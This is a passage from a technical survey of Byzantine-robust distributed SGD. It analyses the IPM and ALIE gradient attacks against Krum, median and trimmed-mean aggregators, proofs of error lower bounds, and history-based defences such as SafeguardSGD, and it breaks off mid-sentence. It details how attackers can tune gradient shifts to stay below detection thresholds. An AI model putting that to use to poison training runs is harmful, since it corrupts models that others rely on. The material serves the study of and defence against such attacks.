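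A more typical case shows why so few workers are enough. Suppose, as in the calculation for ALIE, that the honest errors are independent, so the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2σ²d. The squared distance from the attackers' vector to an honest one is about σ²d + (1 + ε)²‖g‖². With 11 attackers out of 25 workers, Krum scores each vector on its 12 nearest neighbours. An honest vector whose neighbours are all honest scores 12 × 2σ²d = 24σ²d, while a Byzantine vector scores twice its squared distance to an honest one. At ε = 0.1, the Byzantine score is lower as long as the gradient is less than about three times the length of a typical honest error. At ε = 1, the limit is about 1.6 times that length. At ε = 10, it is roughly a seventh of that length, after allowing for the noise in the honest mean that the attackers multiply.

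This estimate agrees with the general theory. At the limit for ε = 0.1, Krum's output misses the honest mean by about 3.3 times the honest error. The bounds that Bareilles and colleagues proved put Krum's worst miss between 2.4 and 5.2 times the honest spread when 11 of 25 workers are attackers.

### The experiments on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer on CIFAR-10. They used 25 workers, each computing gradients on 50 images per round, and averaged every result over ten runs. They let the model train normally before starting the attack, in one case at the 100th pass through the data. They chose new Byzantine workers at random every round, 12 against the median and 11 against Krum, the most that each rule is supposed to tolerate.

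The table gives the results for the two filters, which "Fall of empires" reported as training curves. The last column gives the calculated result of plain averaging with 11 attackers, as a multiple of the honest mean.

| ε | Median, 12 of 25 | Krum, 11 of 25 | Plain average, 11 of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | fails | trains | −3.84 |
| 1 | not tested | fails | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | not tested | fails | 0.34 |
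| 0.1 | fails | fails | 0.52 |
| 0 | stalls | not tested | 0.56 |
| −10 | trains | not tested | 4.96 |

A large ε does the most damage to the median, which counts how many values lie on each side of it and ignores how far away they are. Krum resists a large ε but fails against a small one. The description "small bias" therefore fits only the version of IPM used against Krum. Against the median, the attackers can send obvious outliers, such as vectors ten times as long as the honest mean.

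The median also failed at ε = 0.1, though each round does less harm than at ε = 10. If the true gradient in a coordinate is 0.3σ, attackers using ε = 0.1 send about −0.03σ. The median is usually exactly this value, because some honest values lie below it and others above. At ε = 10 the attackers send about −3σ, which is normally below all the honest values. The median is then the smallest honest value, about −1.4σ, so the step in the wrong direction is more than forty times as large as at ε = 0.1.

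Even ε = 0, where the attackers send zeros, stopped the model from improving. Xie and colleagues suggest that such values can increase the variance of the updates, but a simpler explanation is that, with 12 zeros among 25 values, the median is zero unless all 13 honest workers agree on the sign. If the gradient in a coordinate equals one standard deviation (σ) of the honest values, they all agree in only about 11% of rounds. At 0.3σ they agree in about one round in 500, so most parameters hardly move.

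At ε = −10, the attackers send vectors that point in the direction of the gradient, so the median tends to return a large value with the right sign, and training continues.

Plain averaging behaves differently from both filters. If every attacker sends −εμ, the average is

(n − f − εf)/n · μ

With 11 attackers out of 25 and ε = 0.1, the average is 12.9/25, or about 0.52, of the honest mean. The server still moves downhill at roughly half speed, and doubling the step size would make up the difference. The average changes sign only when ε exceeds (n − f)/f, which is 14/11, or about 1.27, here. At ε = 0.1, both filters fail, while plain averaging, which they were meant to replace, still works. As in the ALIE experiments, averaging dilutes what the attackers send.

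That does not make averaging safe, since an attacker who expects it can choose a larger ε. An attacker who does not know which rule is in use might be able to defeat both with a single value. At ε = 1.5 the average points the wrong way, and by the rough calculation above, Krum would still select the attackers' vector as long as the gradient is shorter than about 1.3 honest errors. Xie and colleagues tested no values of ε between 1 and 10.

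The main tests in "Fall of empires" used the maximum number of attackers for each rule, so it remains unclear how well IPM works with fewer. The paper also does not test an attack on Bulyan, though it suggests that Bulyan might share Krum's weakness.

### Why earlier tests had missed the attack

Blanchard and colleagues had already tried reversing the gradient in 2017. Their attackers sent its opposite, scaled up to a large length, which amounts to IPM with a large ε, the version that Krum resists. Xie and colleagues had done much the same in an earlier paper, *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018), where 6 of 20 workers sent the negative sum of the honest gradients multiplied by 10²⁰. Plain averaging failed, while MultiKrum came close to the best of the rules they compared. Both tests used the right direction, but the vectors were so long that Krum-like rules could easily reject them.

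Yin and colleagues had tested the median with workers that trained on swapped labels. Xie and colleagues think it very likely that such workers produce values on both sides of the honest ones, so that their effects on the median largely cancel. An effective attack puts all the Byzantine values in a coordinate on the side opposite to the gradient. Yin and colleagues also used a much smaller share of Byzantine workers, 2 out of 40 in one test and 1 out of 10 in another, compared with 12 out of 25 in *Fall of Empires*.

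Wrong labels can seriously harm these rules if the attacker chooses them well. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) chose label changes to damage a plain average, then tried the same choices against the median and the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with a small two-layer network, accuracy fell almost as far as under ALIE. Random label changes consistently did less damage. Yin and colleagues' good results therefore owe more to a weak choice of labels, and probably also to the small number of attackers, than to any general resistance to bad data.

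### One formula for both attacks

Guerraoui and colleagues write ALIE and IPM in a common form. In each round, all the Byzantine workers send

μ + ζ · a

where μ is an estimate of the honest mean, a is the direction of the attack and ζ is its strength.

| Attack | Direction a | Strength ζ | Vector sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | the honest standard deviations, all with the same sign | z | μ shifted by z standard deviations |
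| IPM | −μ | 1 + ε | −εμ |

IPM with ε = 0.1 is therefore the case ζ = 1.1. A coefficient of 1.0 cancels the honest mean, and the additional 0.1 reverses the vector's direction.

ALIE and IPM differ mainly in what sets the size of the shift. ALIE's shift is proportional to the honest spread, so it stays large as the gradient shrinks. IPM's shift has length (1 + ε)‖μ‖, so it shrinks with the gradient. When the gradient is half as long as the typical honest error, an IPM shift with ε = 0.1 is about 0.55 honest errors long, ignoring the noise in μ, while an ALIE shift with z = 1 is a full honest error. IPM is therefore easiest to hide late in training, when the honest spread is largest relative to the length of the gradient. Early in training, with a gradient ten times as long as the honest error, the same ε would put the attackers 11 honest errors from the mean.

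IPM also needs an estimate of the gradient's direction. Xie and colleagues let the attackers see the honest gradients, but as with ALIE, an estimate from the attackers' own data would work almost as well. With 11 attackers, its error would be about 0.30 times that of a single honest gradient, compared with 0.27 times for the mean of the 14 honest gradients.

Guerraoui and colleagues compared the two attacks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, with 3 or 6 Byzantine workers out of 15. ALIE with ζ = 1 did more damage than IPM with ζ = 1.1. With three attackers using IPM and the weakest privacy setting, all the filters performed almost equally well. The honest workers added random noise for privacy and sent running averages instead of fresh gradients, so the ranking of the attacks may not carry over to ordinary SGD. They also tested IPM only with ε = 0.1, a value suited to attacking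 Krum, and a larger ε might have harmed the median more.

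## Why small biases add up, and the proof that rules without memory cannot stop them (2020)

"A little is enough" and "Fall of empires" had shown by experiment that small errors can seriously harm training if they keep the same sign. A model with one parameter is enough to explain why. In a paper that first appeared in late 2020, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a server cannot remove the resulting error if it ignores which worker sent which vector.

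### Drift against noise

Suppose the loss is completely flat, so the true gradient is zero. In each round the server's update consists of a random error with standard deviation σ and a constant bias b. With step size γ, after T rounds

- the bias has moved the parameter by γbT
- the noise has moved it by about γσ√T

Random errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, while the total bias grows linearly. The table shows how far each moves the parameters for b = 0.1σ, in units of γσ.

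| Rounds | Moved by bias | Moved by noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

This assumes that the update is as noisy as a single honest gradient, as it is under Krum. If the rule averages 20 honest gradients, the noise in each update falls to 0.22σ, and the same bias adds up to as much as the accumulated noise after only five rounds.

Most losses are not flat, and a slope pulls the model back. Take f(x) = μx²/2, where μ is now the curvature of the loss and no longer the honest mean. The true gradient is μx, so the expected update is

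x(t+1) = x(t) − γ · (μx(t) + b)

The model stops moving, on average, where μx + b = 0, which is at x = −b/μ. At that point the true gradient exactly cancels the bias. The loss there exceeds its minimum by

μ/2 · (b/μ)² = b²/(2μ)

Noise also keeps the model away from the minimum. For small steps it adds about γσ²/4 to the average loss, and the server can make this arbitrarily small by reducing γ, as in ordinary SGD. The loss from the bias, b²/(2μ), does not depend on γ, so smaller steps do not reduce it and only slow training.

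The same bias causes more excess loss where the curvature μ is smaller. With b = 0.1σ, the excess loss is 0.005σ² if μ = 1 and 0.5σ² if μ = 0.01. Most of the excess loss from an attack such as ALIE, which shifts every coordinate, therefore comes from the directions where the loss is nearly flat.

### How many rounds it takes to notice

A server that keeps each worker's past vectors can average them. Over T rounds, the random error in one worker's average shrinks to σ/√T, while a constant bias b stays the same size. The two are equal when

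T = (σ/b)²

For b = 0.1σ that is 100 rounds, the same number as in the table, because both calculations compare bT with σ√T. To be reasonably sure, the server might want the bias to be three times the random error, which takes 900 rounds. (The true gradient changes as the model moves, so in practice the server would compare each worker with the others in the same round.)

Individual attackers are easier to spot than this suggests, because they are a minority and each must deviate by more than the resulting bias. If 20% of the workers are Byzantine and the server takes a plain average, a bias of 0.1σ requires each attacker to shift its vector by 0.5σ. After 4 rounds, the random error in an attacker's own average is as large as this shift. After 36 rounds, it is only a third as large.

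All this depends on the server knowing which vectors came from the same worker. Without that information, it can still average all the vectors it receives and, after many rounds, estimate the overall mean very precisely. But it cannot use that mean to distinguish a true gradient of zero with a bias of 0.1σ from a true gradient of 0.1σ with no bias, because both produce the same value.

### The limit in a single round

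Even in one round, no rule can remove the bias entirely. The first section showed this for fixed inputs, with the lower bound f/(n − 2f) on the robustness coefficient. Karimireddy and colleagues adapt earlier work on robust statistics to show it for random honest gradients. In their example, each honest worker sends σ√(2/δ) with probability δ/2, and 0 otherwise.

With 50 workers and δ = 0.2, each honest worker has a 10% chance of sending 3.16σ and otherwise sends 0, so the server typically receives about five large values and 45 zeros. If everyone is honest, the expected gradient is 0.32σ. But up to ten workers may be Byzantine, so the five large values might all come from attackers, and the honest gradient would then be 0. The server receives the same numbers either way, so whatever it returns will be wrong by at least 0.16σ in one of the cases.

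In general the two possible answers differ by σ√(δ/2), so no rule can guarantee a squared error below the order of δσ². The constant in the printed theorem is four times that of the squared difference in its proof, but the order is correct.

The trimmed mean of Yin and colleagues has a squared error of only about δ²σ², below this limit, because they ruled out heavy tails, whereas the example uses rare values that become more extreme as δ shrinks. With normally distributed gradients, the limit is lower but still not zero. Two normal distributions whose means differ by about 2.5δσ overlap so much that a small fraction δ of Byzantine workers can make them indistinguishable. With 1% of the workers Byzantine, the squared error is then of order 0.0001σ² instead of 0.01σ².

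### Better filters come closer to the limit

The older filters are far from this limit in large models, because their possible error grows with √d. Filters without this problem have existed for some years, but they were too slow for neural networks. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, presented one that takes little more time than reading the vectors. It works as follows:

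1. Find the direction in which the submitted vectors vary most.
2. Measure how far each vector lies from the mean in that direction, and remove vectors at random, with a higher probability the further out they are. The furthest one always goes.
3. Repeat until the largest variance stops changing or the filter has removed too many vectors, then average the rest.

Finding the direction of greatest variance is slow, so the filter first compresses each vector by random projection to a length of order log d, which roughly preserves the distances between vectors. With more than 8,000 parameters, the filter was over 300 times as fast as the earlier version.

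An ALIE shift of 1σ in each of a million coordinates has a length of 1,000σ in a single direction. This filter should detect the attack easily unless the honest noise is also concentrated in that direction. To avoid detection, the attackers would have to make their shift much smaller.

They would not have to give it up. Lee and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most β times the honest standard deviation in the direction where it is greatest, with

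β = √20 · (2/δ + 2)

for δ up to 1/12. The number of parameters does not appear, which is the sense in which the filter is near-optimal, but β is about 116 at δ = 1/12 and larger for smaller δ. The bias of 0.1σ in the first table is more than a thousand times smaller than the proof allows. The true worst case is probably much better than the proof suggests, since the filter stopped all ten attacks in the tests. In the attacks that Lee and colleagues plot, however, the malicious gradients are much larger than the honest ones.

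They acknowledge that an attacker can always send vectors too close to honest ones for any statistical test to separate. They also accept that an attack might succeed with only a small bias in each step, and they leave such attacks outside the scope of their defence.

### The theorem on permutation-invariant algorithms

Karimireddy and colleagues extend the single-round argument to a whole training run. They call an algorithm permutation-invariant if shuffling the workers' names independently in every round doesn't change its output. The median, trimmed mean, geometric median, Krum and Bulyan all have this property, because they don't take into account which worker sent each vector.

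Their theorem says that for any such algorithm there is a training problem, with a loss of curvature μ and honest gradients of variance at most σ², on which the expected excess loss after T rounds is at least of order

δσ²/μ

The problem has a single minimum, and plain SGD without attackers would solve it. The theorem requires δn ≥ 4(1 + log T), where log is the natural logarithm.

The proof describes two situations that look the same to the server but have different solutions. With δ = 0.2 and T = 10,000, the condition requires 205 workers, of which up to 41 may be Byzantine.

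1. In the honest world, all 205 workers follow the protocol. The loss is μx²/2 − Gx with G = 0.18σ, so its minimum is at G/μ. In each round, every worker independently sends μx − 5.48σ with probability 1/30, and μx otherwise. The average of these is μx − 0.18σ, the true gradient, and the variance is just under σ².
2. In the attacked world, the loss is μx²/2 and its minimum is at 0. The 164 honest workers always send μx, without any noise. The Byzantine workers draw a random number C that has the same distribution as the number of large gradients in the honest world. C of them send μx − 5.48σ and the rest send μx.
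3. The imitation works as long as C is at most 41. On average C is only 6.8. A standard inequality for sums of independent events, the Chernoff bound, puts the chance that C exceeds 27 in a given round below 1/(2T). The chance that this happens in any of the T rounds is therefore at most one half, and in reality it is far smaller.
4. As long as it does not happen, the server receives the same collection of vectors in both worlds, with different names attached. A permutation-invariant algorithm then makes the same update in both, so the next round also starts from the same x. After T rounds it has reached the same final point.
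5. That point cannot be close to both 0 and G/μ. The best compromise is halfway between them, where the excess loss in either world is G²/(8μ), or about 0.004σ²/μ.

For general δ, the large gradient has probability δ/6 and G is σ√(δ/6), so the compromise leaves the loss δσ²/(48μ) above its minimum. Allowing for the failure probability in step 3 reduces this by at most half. The printed proof gives only the order of magnitude, as δσ²/(6μ).

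It also contains a misprint. Step 3 requires the Chernoff threshold to be at most δn, so that there are enough Byzantine workers, but the paper reverses the inequality. The intended inequality holds because, under the theorem's condition, the threshold is at most two thirds of δn (here, 27 out of 41).

The bias in this construction is small. On a quadratic, a constant bias of 0.09σ, close to the 0.1σ in the first table, would produce the same excess loss. The server can't correct for the bias because it cannot determine whether the bias is present.

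### The cost of caution without any attackers

The two worlds also show a trade-off in how the server combines gradients. The median ignores the rare large gradients and returns μx in both worlds. This gives the right answer under attack, but when everyone is honest it misses the minimum by G/μ, an error due entirely to the server's use of the median. A plain average finds the minimum when everyone is honest but misses it under attack.

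Something similar happens with ordinary data. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and each further digit was half as common as the one before. All 16 workers were honest, and each used one image per round. Under the median, the geometric median and Krum, the model learned only the two most common digits, and its accuracy stopped at about 75%. Gradients from the other digits were rare and far from the majority, so these rules filtered them out. The trimmed mean did not have this limit.

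### What names would reveal

The two worlds are easy to tell apart if you know which worker sent each gradient. In the honest world, every worker sends a large gradient now and then, so after 30 rounds about 131 of the 205 workers will have sent at least one. In the attacked world, no more than 41 workers send one, however long training lasts.

An algorithm can escape the limit only if the same workers are Byzantine throughout. If the attackers could take over different workers in each round, knowing which worker sent each gradient would not help, and the limit would apply to every algorithm.

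### How far the theorem reaches

The condition on the number of workers, δn ≥ 4(1 + log T), is stricter than the proof needs because it comes from a loose Chernoff bound. With 25 workers, a number used in many experiments, and 5 of them Byzantine, it holds for only one round. With exact probabilities, more than 5 of 25 honest workers would send the large gradient in only about one round in 7,000, so the same proof works for roughly 3,500 rounds. For larger groups, the required number of workers grows slowly with the number of rounds, from 205 for 10,000 rounds to 297 for a million.

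The shape of the noise matters more. In the proof, honest gradients take one of two values, one of them rare and extreme. With normally distributed noise, the calculation for a single round carries over to many rounds, and the remaining loss is of order δ²σ²/μ. This is still above zero, but much smaller than the loss in the proof when there are few attackers.

Karimireddy and colleagues write in their abstract that time-coupled attacks eventually lead to divergence. Divergence normally means that the error grows without limit, but their theorem shows only that the error stays above a certain level. That level is finite for any problem with μ above zero, though it grows without limit as μ approaches zero and the loss gets flatter. Likewise, in the calculation with b, the model drifts forever on a flat loss but settles at −b/μ on a curved one.

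The theorem also covers more than its usual summary, that rules without memory fail, because a server can have a memory and still be permutation-invariant. With server momentum, for example, the server keeps a running average of the aggregated updates. If each update doesn't depend on which worker sent which vector, neither does the running average, so the theorem applies. Averaging over time smooths the update but doesn't remove the bias, which has the same sign in every round. The theorem also applies to any step-size schedule based on past aggregates, and to centred clipping when the workers send fresh gradients, since it stores only the previous aggregate. A method falls outside the theorem only if it links vectors from the same worker across rounds, which worker momentum does by having each worker average its own gradients.

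Karimireddy and colleagues also tested permutation-invariant methods against ALIE, training a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. All the robust rules, including centred clipping without momentum, ended with much lower accuracy than plain averaging without attackers. The main text gives the number of Byzantine workers as 5 and the appendix as 11. The corrected formula allows the shift they used, z ≈ 1.06, with 11 attackers, but only about 0.25 with 5. The test therefore probably had 11 attackers, nearly half the workers.

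### The error left by a given rule

The theorem gives a minimum error for the whole class of algorithms, but a particular rule may do much worse. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, relate the remaining error to the robustness coefficient from the first section, which they write as κ. This coefficient limits a rule's error relative to the spread among honest workers.

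They assume that the loss is smooth, that honest gradients are unbiased with variance at most σ², and that the squared length of the gradient is everywhere at least 2μ times the excess loss. The last assumption, known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, rules out bad flat regions, so it is unlikely to hold throughout the training of a neural network. When the workers send fresh gradients and all hold similar data, the excess loss then falls to a level of order

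κσ²/μ

and no analysis based on κ alone can promise less. When the data differ, the term becomes κσ²/(μ(1 − κB²)), where B measures how much honest gradients disagree in proportion to the length of the true gradient, and there is a further term that does not depend on the noise.

The upper bound in this result shows that, if κB² is small enough and the step sizes are suitable, training under these rules approaches a fixed level of error rather than diverging. Ruan and colleagues also prove an upper bound without the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, but it limits only the average squared length of the gradient, so the model may still end in a flat region where the loss is high.

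The proof of the lower half is the drift calculation in another form. It uses two workers, both honest, and a one-parameter loss μx²/2. If both have the same data, each sends μx + σ or μx − σ with equal probability:

- In half of the rounds the two values agree. Their spread is then zero, and the definition of κ forces the rule to return exactly that value.
- In the other half they differ. Their mean is μx and their spread is σ, so the definition allows an error of up to √κ·σ. The rule in the proof always makes the largest allowed error, in the same direction.

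On average the rule returns μx − √κ·σ/2, so its bias has a constant size of √κ·σ/2. The model settles at x = √κ·σ/(2μ), where the excess loss is κσ²/(8μ).

This proof involves no Byzantine workers. Its rule, which nobody would choose on purpose, stands for the worst that a rule with a given κ might do under attack. The result shows that knowing κ for the median or Krum is not enough to rule out an error this large, but it does not prove that either rule has one. The theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues applies to every permutation-invariant algorithm, but with a smaller error.

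To make the results comparable, the table expresses each as a constant bias on the same quadratic loss. It uses δ = 0.2 in every row except the last, where Krum always selects the attackers' vector.

| Case | Equivalent bias | Excess loss, in units of σ²/μ |
|---|---|---|
| Any permutation-invariant algorithm, from the two-world proof | 0.09σ | 0.004 |
| Worst rule with the lowest possible κ, 1/3 | 0.29σ | 0.04 |
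| Worst rule with Krum's κ, 5 Byzantine workers of 25 | 0.6σ to 1.4σ | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| ALIE with z = 1 against Krum | 1σ | 0.5 |

A better rule could therefore reduce the excess loss perhaps a hundredfold before it reaches the limit for servers that ignore which worker sent each gradient. The first row is also lower than it needs to be, because the proof sets the probability of the large gradient to δ/6 to leave a safe margin. With very many workers, that probability could be almost δ, and the equivalent bias would then be 0.22σ, close to the second row.

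Ruan and colleagues tested the effect of noise on MNIST with 17 workers, no attackers and similar data on every worker. Each worker used one image per round, which made the gradients very noisy. Without worker momentum, MultiKrum, the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median did much worse than plain averaging. Ruan and colleagues take this as support for the κσ² term, but the support is only partial because some robust rules also average fewer gradients, and the extra randomness could explain part of the gap.

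## Excluding workers on their accumulated record (2018–2026)

If the server knows which worker sent each vector, it can add up all the vectors each worker has sent and exclude any worker whose total is too far from the others. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li proposed this in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), eleven months before ALIE appeared.

Alistarh and colleagues wanted to save computation. A server that judges each round separately needs precise gradients. To reach an accuracy of ε, every worker would have to average about 1/ε² samples per round for at least 1/ε rounds, or about 1/ε³ samples in total. Their method instead has each worker use one sample per round and averages across rounds, which takes at most about 1/ε² samples per worker. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, each worker needs 10,000 samples instead of a million.

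### How far an honest total can stray

The drift calculation in the previous section treated an honest worker's errors in different rounds as independent, so their sum grew with the square root of the number of rounds. In training they are not quite independent, because earlier errors affect the model parameters at which the workers compute their next gradients.

The square-root rule survives this complication. A martingale is a running total whose next step averages zero whatever the earlier steps were, and an honest worker's accumulated error fits that description. Alistarh and colleagues use a 1994 inequality by Pinelis. If no single error e is longer than V, then with probability at least 1 − p

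‖e₁ + … + e_T‖ ≤ V · √(2T · log(2/p))

For 10,000 rounds and p = 0.001, the limit is about 390V. A worker whose error had length V and the same direction in every round would reach 10,000V. The formula does not include the number of parameters, but V is usually larger for bigger models.

### Two totals per worker

The server does not know the true gradient, so it compares the workers with one another. For each worker i it keeps two totals, where g(t) is the gradient that the worker sent in round t and x(1) is the starting point:

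- Bᵢ, the sum of the vectors g(t)
- Aᵢ, the sum of the inner products ⟨g(t), x(t) − x(1)⟩

Bᵢ alone would miss an attacker whose errors cancel out. In a model with one parameter, the attacker could send values that are too low whenever the model is to the right of the minimum and too high whenever it is to the left. These errors sum to almost zero, but each one hinders the move towards the minimum.

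The harm depends on the inner product of the error with x(t) − x\*, where x\* is the minimum. The server does not know x\*, but this difference is the sum of x(t) − x(1), which the server knows, and x(1) − x\*, which is constant. Limiting Aᵢ controls the harm from the first part, and limiting Bᵢ controls the harm from the second.

In each round the server does the following:

1. It updates both totals for every worker.
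2. It takes the median of the Aᵢ as a reference. For the vectors Bᵢ, it picks any one that lies close to more than half of the others.
3. It permanently excludes any worker whose Aᵢ is more than 4DV√(TC) from the reference, or whose Bᵢ is more than 4V√(TC) away. Here D is the furthest the model may move from its starting point, and C is log(16nT/p).
4. It also excludes any worker whose latest gradient is more than 4V from a reference gradient for that round.
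5. It updates the model with the gradients of the remaining workers.

With high probability, no honest worker ever crosses these limits. Some Byzantine workers may stay, but only if their accumulated errors are of the same order as an honest worker's. If L limits how fast the gradient can change, the average of the points visited has an excess loss of order

LD²/T + DV/√(nT) + δDV/√T

up to logarithmic factors. The last term is the attackers' contribution. It halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples, whereas a permutation-invariant algorithm can be left with an error that no amount of training removes. Alistarh and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the last two terms by more than logarithmic factors. The two terms are equal when δ = 1/√n, so with 100 workers up to about 10 attackers cost little extra.

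The proof requires the overall loss to be convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, but the loss on a single sample need not be convex. Convexity ensures that the excess loss at x(t) is at most the inner product of the true gradient with x(t) − x\*, so bounding these inner products bounds the excess loss. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, because the gradient at one point gives little information about the direction of a distant minimum.

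### SafeguardSGD

Under the 2018 algorithm's limits, an attacker can also choose when to do its damage. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used this to attack neural network training. Four of ten workers behaved honestly except during five consecutive epochs (passes through the training data), when they multiplied their gradients by −5. Over the whole run, their totals strayed no further than an honest worker's might. When the burst began in the first 75 epochs, the model's weights overflowed within one epoch. When it began after epoch 120, accuracy fell to 11% within two epochs and never recovered above 40%. The paper's explanation covers only the accumulated totals, and the 4V limit on single gradients might stop such a burst if V is small enough.

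SafeguardSGD, the algorithm that they proposed instead, starts its totals afresh at regular intervals. The server keeps a list of workers that it still trusts, which at first contains everyone, and each round proceeds as follows:

1. Each worker on the list sends a gradient. The server adds it to two totals for that worker, one covering a short window of rounds and the other a long window. (It first divides the gradient by the number of workers on the list, which only changes the scale.)
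2. For each window, the server picks a "median" worker, meaning any worker whose total lies within a threshold 𝔗 of the totals of more than half the workers.
3. It removes from the list every worker whose total, in either window, is more than 2𝔗 from the median worker's. The removal takes effect in the next round.
4. It averages this round's gradients from the workers that were on the list when the round began, and updates the model.
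5. When a window ends, its totals return to zero.

The thresholds grow with the square root of the window length. In the basic version, a removed worker never returns. In another version, the server readmits all workers at the end of each long window, so a worker that failed temporarily can rejoin.

An ALIE attacker cannot stay within these thresholds for long, because after T rounds its total is off in proportion to T, while an honest worker's total is off only in proportion to √T. With z = 0.3, the errors after 100 rounds are 30σ for the attacker and 10σ for an honest worker in each coordinate. Two honest totals then differ by about 14σ, while an honest total and a Byzantine one differ by about 32σ, or 2.2 times as much. Allen-Zhu and colleagues measured a similar gap at round 100. The distances between honest totals were between 5.3 and 6.3 in their units, and the distances between honest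 and Byzantine totals were at least 12.5.

### What an attacker can still do below the threshold

A Byzantine worker can avoid exclusion by making its shift smaller. In their experiments, Allen-Zhu and colleagues set the exclusion limit at about 1.5 times the typical distance between honest totals. With that limit, a constant shift in the simple model above goes unnoticed over a window of W rounds only if z is below √(3.5/W), which is 0.034 for their long window of 3,000 rounds. If four of ten workers shift by 0.034σ, a plain average moves by 0.014σ, compared with 0.12σ at z = 0.3. On the quadratic loss of the previous section, where excess loss grows with the square of the bias, the smaller shift causes less than one seventieth as much excess loss.

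The proof also covers attackers that vary their errors within the window. The damage in a single round depends on the inner product of the true gradient and the attackers' error. If the window is short enough that the true gradient barely changes, the damage over the whole window depends on that gradient and the sum of the errors, and the threshold limits this sum. Alistarh and colleagues needed Aᵢ because they summed errors over the entire run, during which the gradient changes a great deal.

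The window is long because of saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. The model leaves such a point slowly because the slope is almost flat at first, and the server has to limit the attackers' total influence throughout that time.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds of order

(δ² + 1/n) · d · (initial loss − lowest loss) / ε⁴

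again up to logarithmic factors, at least a constant fraction of the points visited are approximate local minima. At such a point the gradient is no longer than ε, and the loss does not curve downwards by more than √ε in any direction. The second condition rules out clear saddle points. For a small gradient alone, a single window is enough and the factor d disappears. In a neural network, such a point can still be a poor model.

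The theorem assumes that fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, that the gradient and curvature of the loss change smoothly, and that honest gradients are correct on average, with errors of length at most V. It also requires adding a little random noise to each update to push the model off saddle points, though the experiments relied on the noise already present in SGD.

The thresholds in the proof are much looser than those used in the experiments. With 10 workers, a window of 3,000 rounds and p = 0.01, the proof's formula allows a worker to differ from the median worker by an average of 1.2V per round, so it does not restrict errors of length V. Lowering this to 0.1V would require a window of nearly 600,000 rounds, but the training runs lasted 70,000. The theorem therefore explains why the method works in the long run but explains little about these experiments.

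### Tests against ALIE and IPM

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. Each worker used ten images per round. They ran each combination of attack and defence with three initial step sizes and reported the best accuracy. They compared SafeguardSGD with the median, a geometric median restricted to the submitted vectors, Krum, and Zeno, another rule by Xie and colleagues. Zeno scores each gradient by how much it would lower the loss on a small sample held by the server. SafeguardSGD's short window was one epoch (500 rounds) and its long window was six epochs. Four attackers are too many for Krum with ten workers, so they also tested Krum with three.

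For ALIE they used z = 0.3, a little below the 0.43 that the corrected formula gives. Two of their other four attacks were forms of IPM, one with ε = 1 and one with ε = 0.6 or 0.7, chosen to stay close to SafeguardSGD's limits. In the remaining two, the attackers sent either gradients computed from swapped labels or gradients 1,000 rounds old. SafeguardSGD removed no workers under either attack, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 91%. The table gives test accuracy under ALIE and IPM, in per cent. Training on the honest workers alone reached 91.7% on CIFAR-10 and 68.0% on CIFAR-100.

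| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Median | Geometric median | Krum, 3 attackers | Zeno | SafeguardSGD, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE, z = 0.3 | 91.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 33.4 | 68.0 |
| IPM, ε = 1 | 92.1 | 22.0 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 22.4 | 68.1 |
| IPM, ε = 0.7 | 92.1 | 21.6 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 33.4 | 64.9 |
| IPM, ε = 0.6 | 89.3 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 28.7 | 74.5 | 60.0 |

Under ALIE and under IPM with ε = 1, SafeguardSGD removed all four attackers within 150 rounds, or 0.2% of the training run. A second ALIE test, with 24 Byzantine workers out of 50 and z of about 1.5, had a similar outcome.

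The weakest form of IPM did the most harm. At ε = 0.6, SafeguardSGD removed no workers, so the server averaged all ten gradients. The average still pointed the right way, but at 36% of its proper length. Accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on CIFAR-100, so an attack that stays below the threshold can still do noticeable damage on a harder task. The attack probably escaped detection partly because the IPM shift follows the true gradient, whose direction changes as the model trains. The attackers' errors then partly cancel over a window, unlike those of ALIE.

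At ε = 0.7, the server caught some of the attackers in most runs. The second window helped on CIFAR-100, where SafeguardSGD with both windows removed two attackers in each of three runs and reached 64.9%. With a single window of three epochs, it removed one attacker in one run and none in the other two, and reached 59.8%.

The comparison used four attackers out of ten workers, which is close to the most that any rule can tolerate and makes the older filters look especially weak. Against IPM with ε = 1, plain averaging reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than any of the rival filters. SafeguardSGD's advantage over averaging in that test was about 11 points, much less than its advantage over the median. Allen-Zhu and colleagues weakened IPM until it escaped exclusion, but they did not test ALIE with z reduced in the same way.

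### Objections and replies

Karimireddy and colleagues, who were developing their own defence at the same time, objected to the assumption that honest workers' errors never exceed a fixed length V. Even normally distributed noise violates it, because such noise has no maximum. Allen-Zhu and colleagues partly addressed this in a footnote, stating that their results also hold, up to logarithmic factors, if the probability of long errors falls as fast as it does for a normal distribution. They did not write out the proof, and this condition would still exclude heavy-tailed noise, in which rare errors are very large. Karimireddy and colleagues assume only that the variance is limited, but they acknowledge that their result is weaker because their method may end at a saddle point.

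They also objected that SafeguardSGD needed different thresholds for different attacks. The values were 1 and 2 for one attack and 2 and 7 for another, while a real attacker can change its method after the server has fixed its settings. The revised paper of Allen-Zhu and colleagues largely removes this problem. It uses the same windows throughout and recalculates the thresholds in every round:

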